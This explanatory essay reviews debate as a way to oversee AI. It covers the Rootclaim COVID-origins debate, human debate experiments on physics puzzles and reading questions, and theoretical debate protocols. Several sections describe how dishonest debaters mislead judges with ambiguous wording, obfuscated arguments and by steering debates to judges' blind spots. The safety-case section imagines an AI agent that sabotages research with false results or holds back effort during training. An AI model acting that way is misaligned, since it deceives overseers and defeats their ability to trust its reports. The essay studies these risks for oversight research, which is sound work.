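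Miller's slide is still a good example of a common mistake, multiplying many small probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an engineer would choose one odd feature and a 1 in 20 chance of a second. Multiplying gives 1 in 200. But an engineer deliberately testing odd designs might well choose both, so the true figure could be as high as 1 in 20. Even without Miller and Wilf, the highest and lowest of the four remaining totals differ by a factor of about 80. That didn't affect who won, because all four favoured an animal origin by a wide margin, but it could easily have reversed the answer on a closer question.

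### The verdicts and the loser's reply

Both judges decided for Miller, Stansifer in about 30,000 words and van Treuren in about 10,000. Both said that their calculations were secondary. Stansifer was "not convinced that this Bayesian calculation is even an appropriate way" to estimate the odds, but thought it fair to attempt one after criticising Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren was relieved to reach the same conclusion by ordinary judgment and by calculation. He thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the numbers.

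Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had raised its probability of a leak. Its reply to Alexander put the figure at 94%. Wilf respected the judges but thought they had made mistakes with probabilities. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he complained that his side had stated its evidence cautiously and Miller had not, and that judges who could not decide between the two had settled on "some average". Wilf said he could have called the furin site a one-in-a-million event under a natural origin, but claimed only one in 20 to allow for error. Combined with Miller's factor of 10,000 for the market, one in 20 leaves odds of 500 to 1 for an animal origin, whereas one in a million would have left odds of 100 to 1 for a leak.

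This is a weakness in any debate where a judge takes stated numbers at face value, because it penalises the more careful side. It probably explains less of this verdict than Wilf thinks, because the judges say they put little weight on the arithmetic.

Wilf also argued that factors as large as 10,000 are rarely credible. A DNA match may have a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring by coincidence, but laboratories mix up samples much more often than that. If both sides seem to have evidence this strong, something very improbable has happened whoever is right, so a mistake in the analysis is more likely. Alexander accepted this and lowered some of his figures, but pointed out that there is no obvious point at which to stop lowering them. Someone who listed a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise, and gave each a 1% chance to avoid overconfidence, would conclude that it had only a 37% chance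 of rising tomorrow.

The other complaint was about the format. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any objection. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, but thought the judges had lost sight of the larger picture while Miller won the argument on one detail after another. He now wants debates in writing, with more chances to learn what the judges are thinking. Alexander sympathised with both changes but doubted they would have altered the result, because Wilf's evidence had held up less well under questioning. Miller made at least one error, about which mutations the virus would acquire in laboratory mice, and admitted it. Written exchanges would give an opponent more time to catch such errors. Wilf offered a rematch, but Miller declined.

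People who watched seem to have changed their minds more than Wilf did. Alexander went from about 50% to 90% for an animal origin. Bettors on a prediction market first gave Wilf's side a 70% chance of winning, but shifted toward Miller as the videos came out. On a separate market about the origin, the probability of a leak fell only from about 70% to 60%. Many of those bettors had probably not watched, or they may have thought that Miller was the better debater but wrong. Some readers remained firmly opposed. The physicist Michael Weissman, whose own Bayesian analysis favours a leak, later wrote in his *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that Alexander had got the reasoning wrong.

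### Where the question stands

The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 after almost three and a half years of work. In *COVID’s origins*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. But the group could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, and Health Policy Watch reported that the group's chair called the question inconclusive until more data arrive.

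The American government takes the opposite view. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, released documents and said they showed that Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, had influenced intelligence assessments of the virus's origin (IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026)). Her accusation is about how officials reached their assessments, so it is not direct evidence of where the virus came from.

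Ashish Jha, who coordinated President Biden's COVID-19 response, has also changed his mind. Turley (2026) quotes him in *This is Going to Surprise Some People* as saying that he thought the outbreak was almost surely natural when he joined the White House, but now considers a leak more likely because of information he has seen since. Outsiders may not be able to check all of that information. American intelligence records on the subject remain secret, and Kamb (2026) reports in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired officer disputes the government's reasons for withholding them.

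### Marking a judge without an answer key

Nobody can check this verdict against a known answer, but we can check whether other informed people agree with it. Around the time of the verdict, a group of superforecasters gave an animal origin a 75% chance. If the judges and the forecasters were each right 80% of the time and had worked independently, their agreement would raise the chance that they were right to 94%. But the forecasters listed the debate among the ten sources they found most interesting. If they had simply adopted the judges' verdict, the chance would stay at 80%.

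The same caution applies to the two judges. Before the debate, Miller estimated that he had a 20% chance of losing a fair judge's vote to Wilf, and only a 4% chance of losing both votes if they were independent. But both judges watched the same debaters, so if Miller had performed badly or persuaded them of something false, it would probably have affected both votes.

Even conclusive evidence of the virus's origin would not show how good these judges are, because someone tossing a coin would have had an even chance of being right. Van Treuren's odds of 300 to 1 imply that he would be wrong in about one of every 300 such cases. Testing that would take hundreds of comparable disputes with known answers.

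Disputants can't reliably grade their own work either. Rootclaim counts its analysis of a chemical attack in Syria as a confirmed success, but the confirmation came from a volunteer investigation connected with Rootclaim, and Western governments still reject the conclusion. Alexander proposed a better test, in which Wilf would train five people in his method and see whether they independently reached similar probabilities. Large differences would show that the method was unreliable, but similar answers could still all be wrong.

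An examiner could check whether a judge got some of the smaller questions right, such as when Mr Chen fell ill or whether the intermediate viruses were software errors. But the judges also had to decide how much each point mattered. The most important point was how likely a leaked virus was to surface first at a market, and there is no agreed figure to check their estimates against.

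## Human debaters before judges who lack the expertise

A judge in AI debate would usually have little time and know much less than the debaters, unlike the judges of the COVID-19 debate. Researchers at OpenAI and New York University have tested this setup with human debaters, using questions with known answers.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

A physicist who is paid according to how good their answers look to a layperson will give answers that look good, whether or not they are correct. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues expect the same when laypeople grade an AI system that knows more physics than they do. At OpenAI in the second half of 2019, they looked for rules under which a layperson could reliably get the correct answer from two rival experts.

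The researchers took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It doesn't, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.) One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a few points over a baseline.

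At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. Crowd workers judged these debates poorly because they rushed, but clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters were not reliable either. Dishonest debaters would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or ask a new one. They could also set up the problem in a misleading way, so that a series of true statements led to the wrong answer.

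Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced recursion. Both debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's. One disputed claim then becomes the whole subject of the next round, and this continues until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In theory, even one false claim is enough to make a dishonest debater lose, because the opponent will steer the debate to it.

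In practice, dishonest debaters escaped refutation by using ambiguous words. Suppose one says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. There are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If challenged on either range, the debater can defend the count by reading "between" to include 5, but the total then counts 5 twice. In the physics debates, "the iceberg's displacement" could include the trapped air or leave it out, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the difference.

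The remedy was to let the honest debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the original statement. The copy has no record of which claim the debate later turned to, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says that "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the honest debater attacks the total. If it says that 5 is excluded, the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes in that range. If it gives different answers, the honest debater can show them to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied as AI systems can, but they could replay the debate from the original statement, or have a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answer the question.

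By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had a longer list of failures and remedies.

| What went wrong | Rule that answered it |
|---|---|
| A debater avoided giving precise answers | Each round narrows to one disputed claim |
| True claims added up to a misleading picture | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A claim was too vague to call true or false | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
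| A debater changed the meaning of a word | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy |
| A debater kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| A debater who claimed 99.99% certainty usually beat one who honestly claimed 98% | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities |

They also screened the judges, who had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who were attentive but not good at physics.

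### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano could not fix the last problem they found. They saw an early sign of it when Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

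Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with an argument that depends on all 100 of its steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater has other evidence that the claim is false but doesn't know which step is wrong. A judge who studied the faulty step closely enough would spot the mistake, but nothing about that step stands out. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one, so a judge who examines one step will almost certainly find it sound.

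More rounds do not help an honest debater who doesn't know where the error is. One who knew could reach it in seven rounds, because each round could halve the number of steps in dispute (100, 50, 25 and so on). One who doesn't know has to guess which half to challenge each time. The chance of guessing right seven times in a row is 1 in 128, roughly the same as the chance of picking the flawed step at random. A wrong guess can't be corrected, because later rounds only divide the half already chosen. The last round will therefore almost always be about a sound step, and the dishonest debater will win it.

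Irving and colleagues had hoped that a single line of argument could stand in for a whole tree of possible arguments, but it can do so only if the honest player knows which line to follow.

The judge can't solve the problem by checking a few steps either. Suppose the judge begins at even odds on whether all 100 steps are sound or exactly one is faulty. After checking ten random steps and finding them all sound, the judge should be only 53% confident in the argument, and after 50, only 67%. Reaching 90% takes 89 steps, which is nearly all the work that debate was supposed to save the judge.

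Honest arguments can be as long as obfuscated ones, so a judge who rejected all long arguments would reject some honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano tried to write out honest arguments for two of the physics questions. Each argument had around 30 claims before it was half finished, and an error in any one of many of those claims could have undermined the whole argument. A dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument if arguments stand until someone finds a flaw. If the judge must instead check all of an argument before accepting it, the dishonest debater can defeat a true claim by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere.

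People can construct arguments whose flaws they can't find. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these is wrong. If A is true, the second fails because F is false, and if A is false, the first fails. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. A similar trick splits each assertion in two again, and seven levels of splitting produce 128 assertions, only one of them false. In ordinary language, the debater picks supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

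A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. However, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that this approach is needlessly messy. A layperson can't check that reason step by step, even if it is excellent.

Barnes and Christiano think judges can still trust an argument if it is short enough for someone to search completely, or if it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. If it took 20 errors to make the 100-step argument wrong, checking ten steps at random would reveal at least one of them about 90% of the time. But they believe many important decisions can't be justified with either kind of argument. Later researchers have designed protocols meant to prevent obfuscation.

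This work showed that people can construct such arguments, but did not measure how often judges fall for them. The researchers had dropped their planned statistical comparisons and mainly debated each other, which let them find failures quickly. They also found obfuscation less clearly useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater can use simpler tricks.

### Short debates about stories

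The New York University studies measured how accurately judges answered questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer to each question. To create an information gap, they let the debaters read a story that the judge had little or no time to read. Most of the stories were science fiction of about 5,000 words.

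Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers. Each wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the answers they were assigned, right or wrong, and supported them with one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges were crowd workers who had 90 seconds with each story. They saw either the story alone, the story with quotations from both sides, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

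These writers had not answered each other, so the team added a round of rebuttal. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers attacked the existing arguments, again with quotations. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the better half, who had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain if unsure. With only the story and quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With the arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, whether or not they saw the arguments.

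Bad writing probably doesn't explain this. Two people rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average. Arguments for correct answers also received higher ratings than those for wrong ones.

### Longer debates and a wider gap

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used harder questions from the same collection and changed several other things at once. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages the debaters quoted from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not invent them. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument.

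The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, could ask questions, and chose whether to continue. Each judge received a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p was their final probability for the correct answer and t was the number of times they had continued. This rewarded honest probabilities and discouraged needlessly long debates. The penalty was small enough that a judge who was 90% confident would benefit from another round if it raised that confidence by only two percentage points.

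In consultancy, a single adviser argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, with twice as much space per turn as a debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. With GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, they found no significant difference between the two methods.

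The ten-point advantage is encouraging but not very secure. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, months after the debates had begun, so the two methods had different mixes of participants. The result remained barely significant after they adjusted for who was judging. Judges also varied a lot in skill. The best two judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them.

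The researchers recorded what had gone wrong in every wrong verdict, often more than one thing. The percentages imply that these verdicts came from 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Problem | Share of wrong verdicts in debates | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
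| Dishonest side exploited the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters did not answer each other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | Not applicable | 52% |

Many of the mistakes in debates look fixable. Judges could be required to wait one more round before deciding, both after the first round and after changing their minds, and more skilled debaters would miss less evidence. But a more skilled dishonest debater would also be harder to beat, and the researchers could not easily tell how many debates the dishonest side had lost through its own mistakes. In consultancy, where dishonest human consultants already fooled the judge 40% of the time, greater skill seems likely to make things worse, because nobody else can reveal what the consultant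 leaves out.

Overconfidence was a problem too. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. This is consistent with the OpenAI work, because judges in the story debates could be certain of marked quotations, and the questions needed few steps. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. OpenAI's physics debaters had no text to quote, and some of their arguments needed dozens of claims.

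### Why the reading studies disagree

The three studies differed in several ways.

| | One turn | Two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges saw of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes | Only quotations, with no time limit |
| Rebuttal | None | One round | Until the judge stopped |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Compared with | Quotations from both sides | Quotations from both sides | One adviser |
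| Benefit of debate | None found | None found | 10 points |

Extra length alone is an unlikely explanation, since the longer debates averaged fewer than three rounds. Michael and colleagues think the possibility of another round mattered more. A debater who expects to defend a claim has more reason to avoid a false one, while the writers in the earlier studies never had to answer criticism of what they wrote. They also point out that judges who can skim the story may pay little attention to the arguments. Time pressure seems to be a weaker explanation, since giving judges anywhere from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot tests of the one-turn task, and five minutes with the story did not make the arguments useful in the two-turn study.

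Skill may have mattered, but the earlier studies also used professional writers, and nobody put the two groups of debaters through the same task.

The studies' different comparisons probably explain much of the difference in their results. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has evidence selected by both sides. Michael and colleagues asked whether an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise hear from one adviser. Both answers could be right if much of an opponent's value comes from finding evidence the other side would rather leave out. The one-turn study found that quotations from both sides helped, and about half of the wrong verdicts in consultancies involved evidence that the judge never obtained.

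The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together. An opponent chooses different evidence, and a claim that an informed opponent leaves unchallenged becomes more believable. Changing only one feature at a time could separate these effects, but none of the three experiments did so.

### Evidence from legal procedure

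Courts have relied on opposed advocates for centuries, and in the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began to test the practice experimentally. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* describes a 1972 experiment in which Thibaut, Walker and Allan Lind asked students to judge a man who had used force in a tavern fight. The students heard 25 statements favourable to the man and 25 unfavourable ones, read out either by two opposed advocates or by one neutral person. Who read the statements made no significant difference to students with no prior expectation. Students whom the experimenters had led to expect guilt were less likely to find the man guilty when they heard two advocates.

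This experiment tested judges who began with a bias, which the reading studies left out, since nearly all of Michael and colleagues' judges began close to even odds. Damaska objects that nobody had established whether the man's response was lawful, so the students who resisted their bias may have reached the wrong verdict. The experiment therefore shows that opposed advocates can weaken a judge's expectations, but it doesn't show that they make the judge more accurate.

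A second experiment examined what evidence reaches the judge. In Lind, Thibaut and Walker's *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), 104 law students bought facts about a similar case and chose which to pass on. Some represented a client, and others were told to help the court reach a fair decision. Pairs of opposed advocates did not give the judge more facts overall, but advocates with a weak case searched harder and passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. When the available facts were split 25% to 75%, the opposed pairs presented a split of about 36% to 64%, while pairs working for the court roughly kept the original proportions.

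This tilt toward the weaker side is useful if the first evidence found is unrepresentative, but otherwise it makes the contest look closer to the judge than the facts justify. AI debate could have the same effect, particularly when the rules give both sides equal space, so a judge should not take a similar number of good points on each side as a sign that the evidence is balanced.

Legal research also suggests that merely being assigned a side can entrench people. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to sides of a case. Within 40 minutes, their predictions were substantially biased toward the side they represented, even though they had no reputation or published theory to protect. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article in the *Annual Review of Law & Social Science*, argues that such roles distort how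 people interpret evidence as well as what they believe. An advocate's sincere confidence is therefore weak evidence that the advocate is right.

Critics of adversarial trials say that the side with more money or the better lawyer has an unfair advantage. Michael and colleagues point out that using copies of one AI model to argue both sides would remove much of this imbalance. Instead of adversarial trials, many countries have a neutral magistrate investigate the case. An AI system could do that job only if people already knew how to make it seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

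## Debate protocols designed for limited judges

The human experiments tested debate rules and recorded how well judges did. Some theorists have instead looked for rules under which they can prove that the honest side will win, even if the judge can check very little. Their proofs treat the debaters as computer programs and the judge as a program or a source of yes-or-no answers. How far the proofs apply to real debates depends on whether real judges and debaters behave as the proofs assume.

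### One path through a tree of claims

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) The judge can add and can test one number, but has no time to test them all. We can picture the claims as a tree. At the top is the claim about 1 to 16. Below it are separate claims about 1 to 8 and 9 to 16, and each of these splits in two again, down to a bottom row of 16 claims about single numbers. Alice and Bob follow one path through the tree:

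1. Alice says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the three.
2. Alice says that there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the two.
3. Alice says that 13 and 14 include one prime, and that 15 and 16 include one. Bob challenges the claim about 15 and 16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The tree contains 31 claims, but the judge has checked only four sums and one number. Alice's figures must add up at every step, so if her total is false, she must also make a false claim about at least one of the two halves. If her total had been right, she could have answered truthfully throughout, and Bob would have had no false claim to expose. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million numbers.

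Irving and colleagues used prime counting to illustrate a general theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system proposes answers and the judge checks them, together they can solve problems in the class NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. A debate with many rounds can solve problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge of limited ability who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

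Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because they don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The analogy also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. With numbers of up to 100 digits, the prime-counting debate would last only about 330 rounds. But Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the best method the paper mentions would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps to count the primes. In practice, Alice could therefore make up a total that Bob could not refute.

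### Limiting the honest side's work

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols that limit the work required of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater can win without much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, if the solution takes a million steps, the honest debater needs on the order of 20 million steps. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the problem is.

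The main example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma in a contract or law can cost millions, but people can't read every long draft a system produces during training. In outline, one debater writes the contract and the full reasoning behind it, the other points to a step that looks wrong, and a person judges that step.

The protocols treat human judgement as a black box. The debaters can predict what a person would say about a clause, but can't derive it from a formula. Well-known theorems let a weak computer check the work of a single powerful, untrusted one, but these theorems fail when the work relies on a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by making two systems compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends proofs with a single AI system to some computations that rely on a black box, so an opponent may not always be necessary.

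The drawback is that the honest debater has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that means explaining how and why every part works. Writing everything out prevents obfuscated arguments, because the opponent can go through every step, but it loses much of the advantage of the tree, in which debaters spell out only the part they disagree about.

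### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting claims into parts but gave the opponent an easier job. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw in the argument made by Alice, the prover.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that they agree.
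2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few parts that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on each other. Together these imply a new probability for the whole claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference and Bob loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points and he gains them.
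5. Alice picks one part, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that part, usually with higher stakes. In the last round the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's answer replaces Bob's new probability.

Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the claim is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these ten claims are true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Under the older rules, her opponent Bob had to pick the false one and would usually have failed.

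Now he can give each statement a 90% probability and add that exactly one of them is false. This implies that Alice's main claim has no chance of being true, which is what he said at the start, so she gains nothing from the comparison. She can't gain from a single range either. If she says 90% is too low for one statement, and someone could check it, she would have a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, for an average of zero.

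The protocol must also let Alice win when she is right. Suppose her claim is true and depends on two parts, but Bob gives the claim only a 40% probability, which Alice says is too low. If Bob then admits that both parts are certain, the implied probability jumps to 100%, and he is penalized for the difference. If he sticks to 40%, he has to put at least one part at 70% or lower. Alice picks that part, and eventually Bob must either contradict himself or face a human judge.

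However, Bob's error in this example has shrunk from 60 points to 30. If the claim depended on 60 parts, he could hide the same error by giving each part a 99% probability and saying that no two would fail together. Alice would then gain little by challenging any single figure, because each would be only slightly off.

The protocol therefore needs to assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Suppose that is 40 studies out of 60, and each study has a 1% chance of being wrong. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which can happen at most 4% of the time, even if the errors are correlated. An argument with 60 necessary steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, could fail up to 60% of the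 time.

If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, so the protocol may reject many true claims. A dishonest Alice still can't expect to win. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checkable Lean proofs for mathematical claims and leave less exact claims to debate.

The guarantee has other limits:

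- It concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate.
- The bound on Bob's computation rises steeply with the number of parts. It includes a factor of 64 if each claim has two parts, and about a billion if each has ten.
- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its recipe for constructing one requires knowing the right answers already. Training would have to find the strategy some other way.
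- Honest and dishonest answers may earn only slightly different rewards. With five rounds and the stability of the drug example, it could take on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal.

An earlier version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

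### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect.

In the main construction, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob writes down the number of a step he considers wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then looks up that step's result and its two inputs, which are one bit each. If the calculation has about a million steps, Bob's number takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and the judge reads 23 bits in total. For a trillion steps, the total is 43.

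The main theorem is that if debate can efficiently decide a problem, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better, because each bit it reads can at most double the number of places it might look next. For a million-bit question in which every bit could matter, the judge therefore needs to read about 20 bits. Choosing the places at random would save at most about three bits.

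According to the paper, a judge needs to read around 20 bits to decide a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That seems too optimistic, because the construction achieves this only when the calculation is about as long as the question. But even 43 bits is very little to read. A more serious limitation is that the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The bit count also doesn't measure the effort of understanding, since a person can read "step 614,207" in a second and then need a week to understand the step.

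### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The case depends on four claims.

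| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | It may avoid some winning moves in training so that training doesn't reinforce them |
| Being good at the game makes it mostly honest | Obfuscated or unstable arguments could win or lose wrongly, or people could misjudge the final questions |
| It stays honest when the company uses it | Its work may differ from its training tasks, so training has to continue |
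| A few errors can't do unacceptable harm | A small number of well-chosen false results might be enough |

The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. If 1% of the agent's actions are bad and sabotage takes 20 bad actions, a project with 500 actions will contain only five bad ones on average. But a 1% average could mean that every action is bad in one project out of a hundred, so the case needs a limit on how far errors can cluster. The plan is to keep the agent in a data centre with no outside connection, reset it after each project, and debate the resulting paper several times before anyone uses it.

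The second claim depends on good human input. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, too large to carry out, that writes out every argument and counterargument and asks people to judge them all. Debate is a way to reach the answer this process would give without running it in full. If people misjudge the small questions at the bottom of this tree of arguments, even a perfect debate will reproduce their mistakes. Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument is "not strong with current techniques" and present it mainly as a guide to further research.

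### When judges share the same blind spots

Unlike random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many debates, judges' systematic mistakes persist, and a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to look for them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, say 1%, without assuming that anyone knows which. Bob may then overrule the human judge on up to 1% of questions. A frozen copy of Bob decides whether to overrule each answer, so he can't change his policy during the debate. If Alice can still win, her argument must survive any set of human errors of that size.

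It matters which questions the 1% refers to. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate toward those questions. Developers could instead measure the error rate on the questions debaters put to judges, but they would have less reason to expect it to be small.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. Dai also worried that the questions relevant to one dispute might make up far less than 1% of all questions, in which case Bob could overrule every answer that mattered and an honest Alice would lose. One reply suggested estimating the error rate by comparing judges' answers with those of larger, more expert teams. Another option was to raise the allowance until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. That would set the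 allowance near the highest level that still permits progress, which may not be a safe level.

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, develops this idea as "debate-by-jury" in a talk on oversight, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* Voudouris argues that juries help when jurors make fairly independent errors but can make things worse when jurors share a bias.

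Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time on most questions but only 30% of the time on questions in a shared blind spot. If their errors are otherwise independent, a majority vote of nine jurors will be right 98% of the time on ordinary questions and 10% of the time in the blind spot. If one debate in ten is about a question in the blind spot, the jury is right 89% of the time and a single judge 75%. But if debaters can steer half of all debates there, the jury is right 54% of the time and a single judge 55%, so choosing jurors with different blind spots would matter more than adding jurors.

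In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five weaknesses of human supervision that need more research, including biased judgement and the fact that people hold different and contested values. A larger jury is less useful for the second problem, because jurors may disagree without any of them being mistaken.

### Disputes about how to weigh evidence

The theorems define the right answer as the output of a fixed procedure. In the prime-counting debate, that procedure is addition, which neither side disputes. The two sides in the COVID-19 debate disagreed mainly about how much weight to give each fact.

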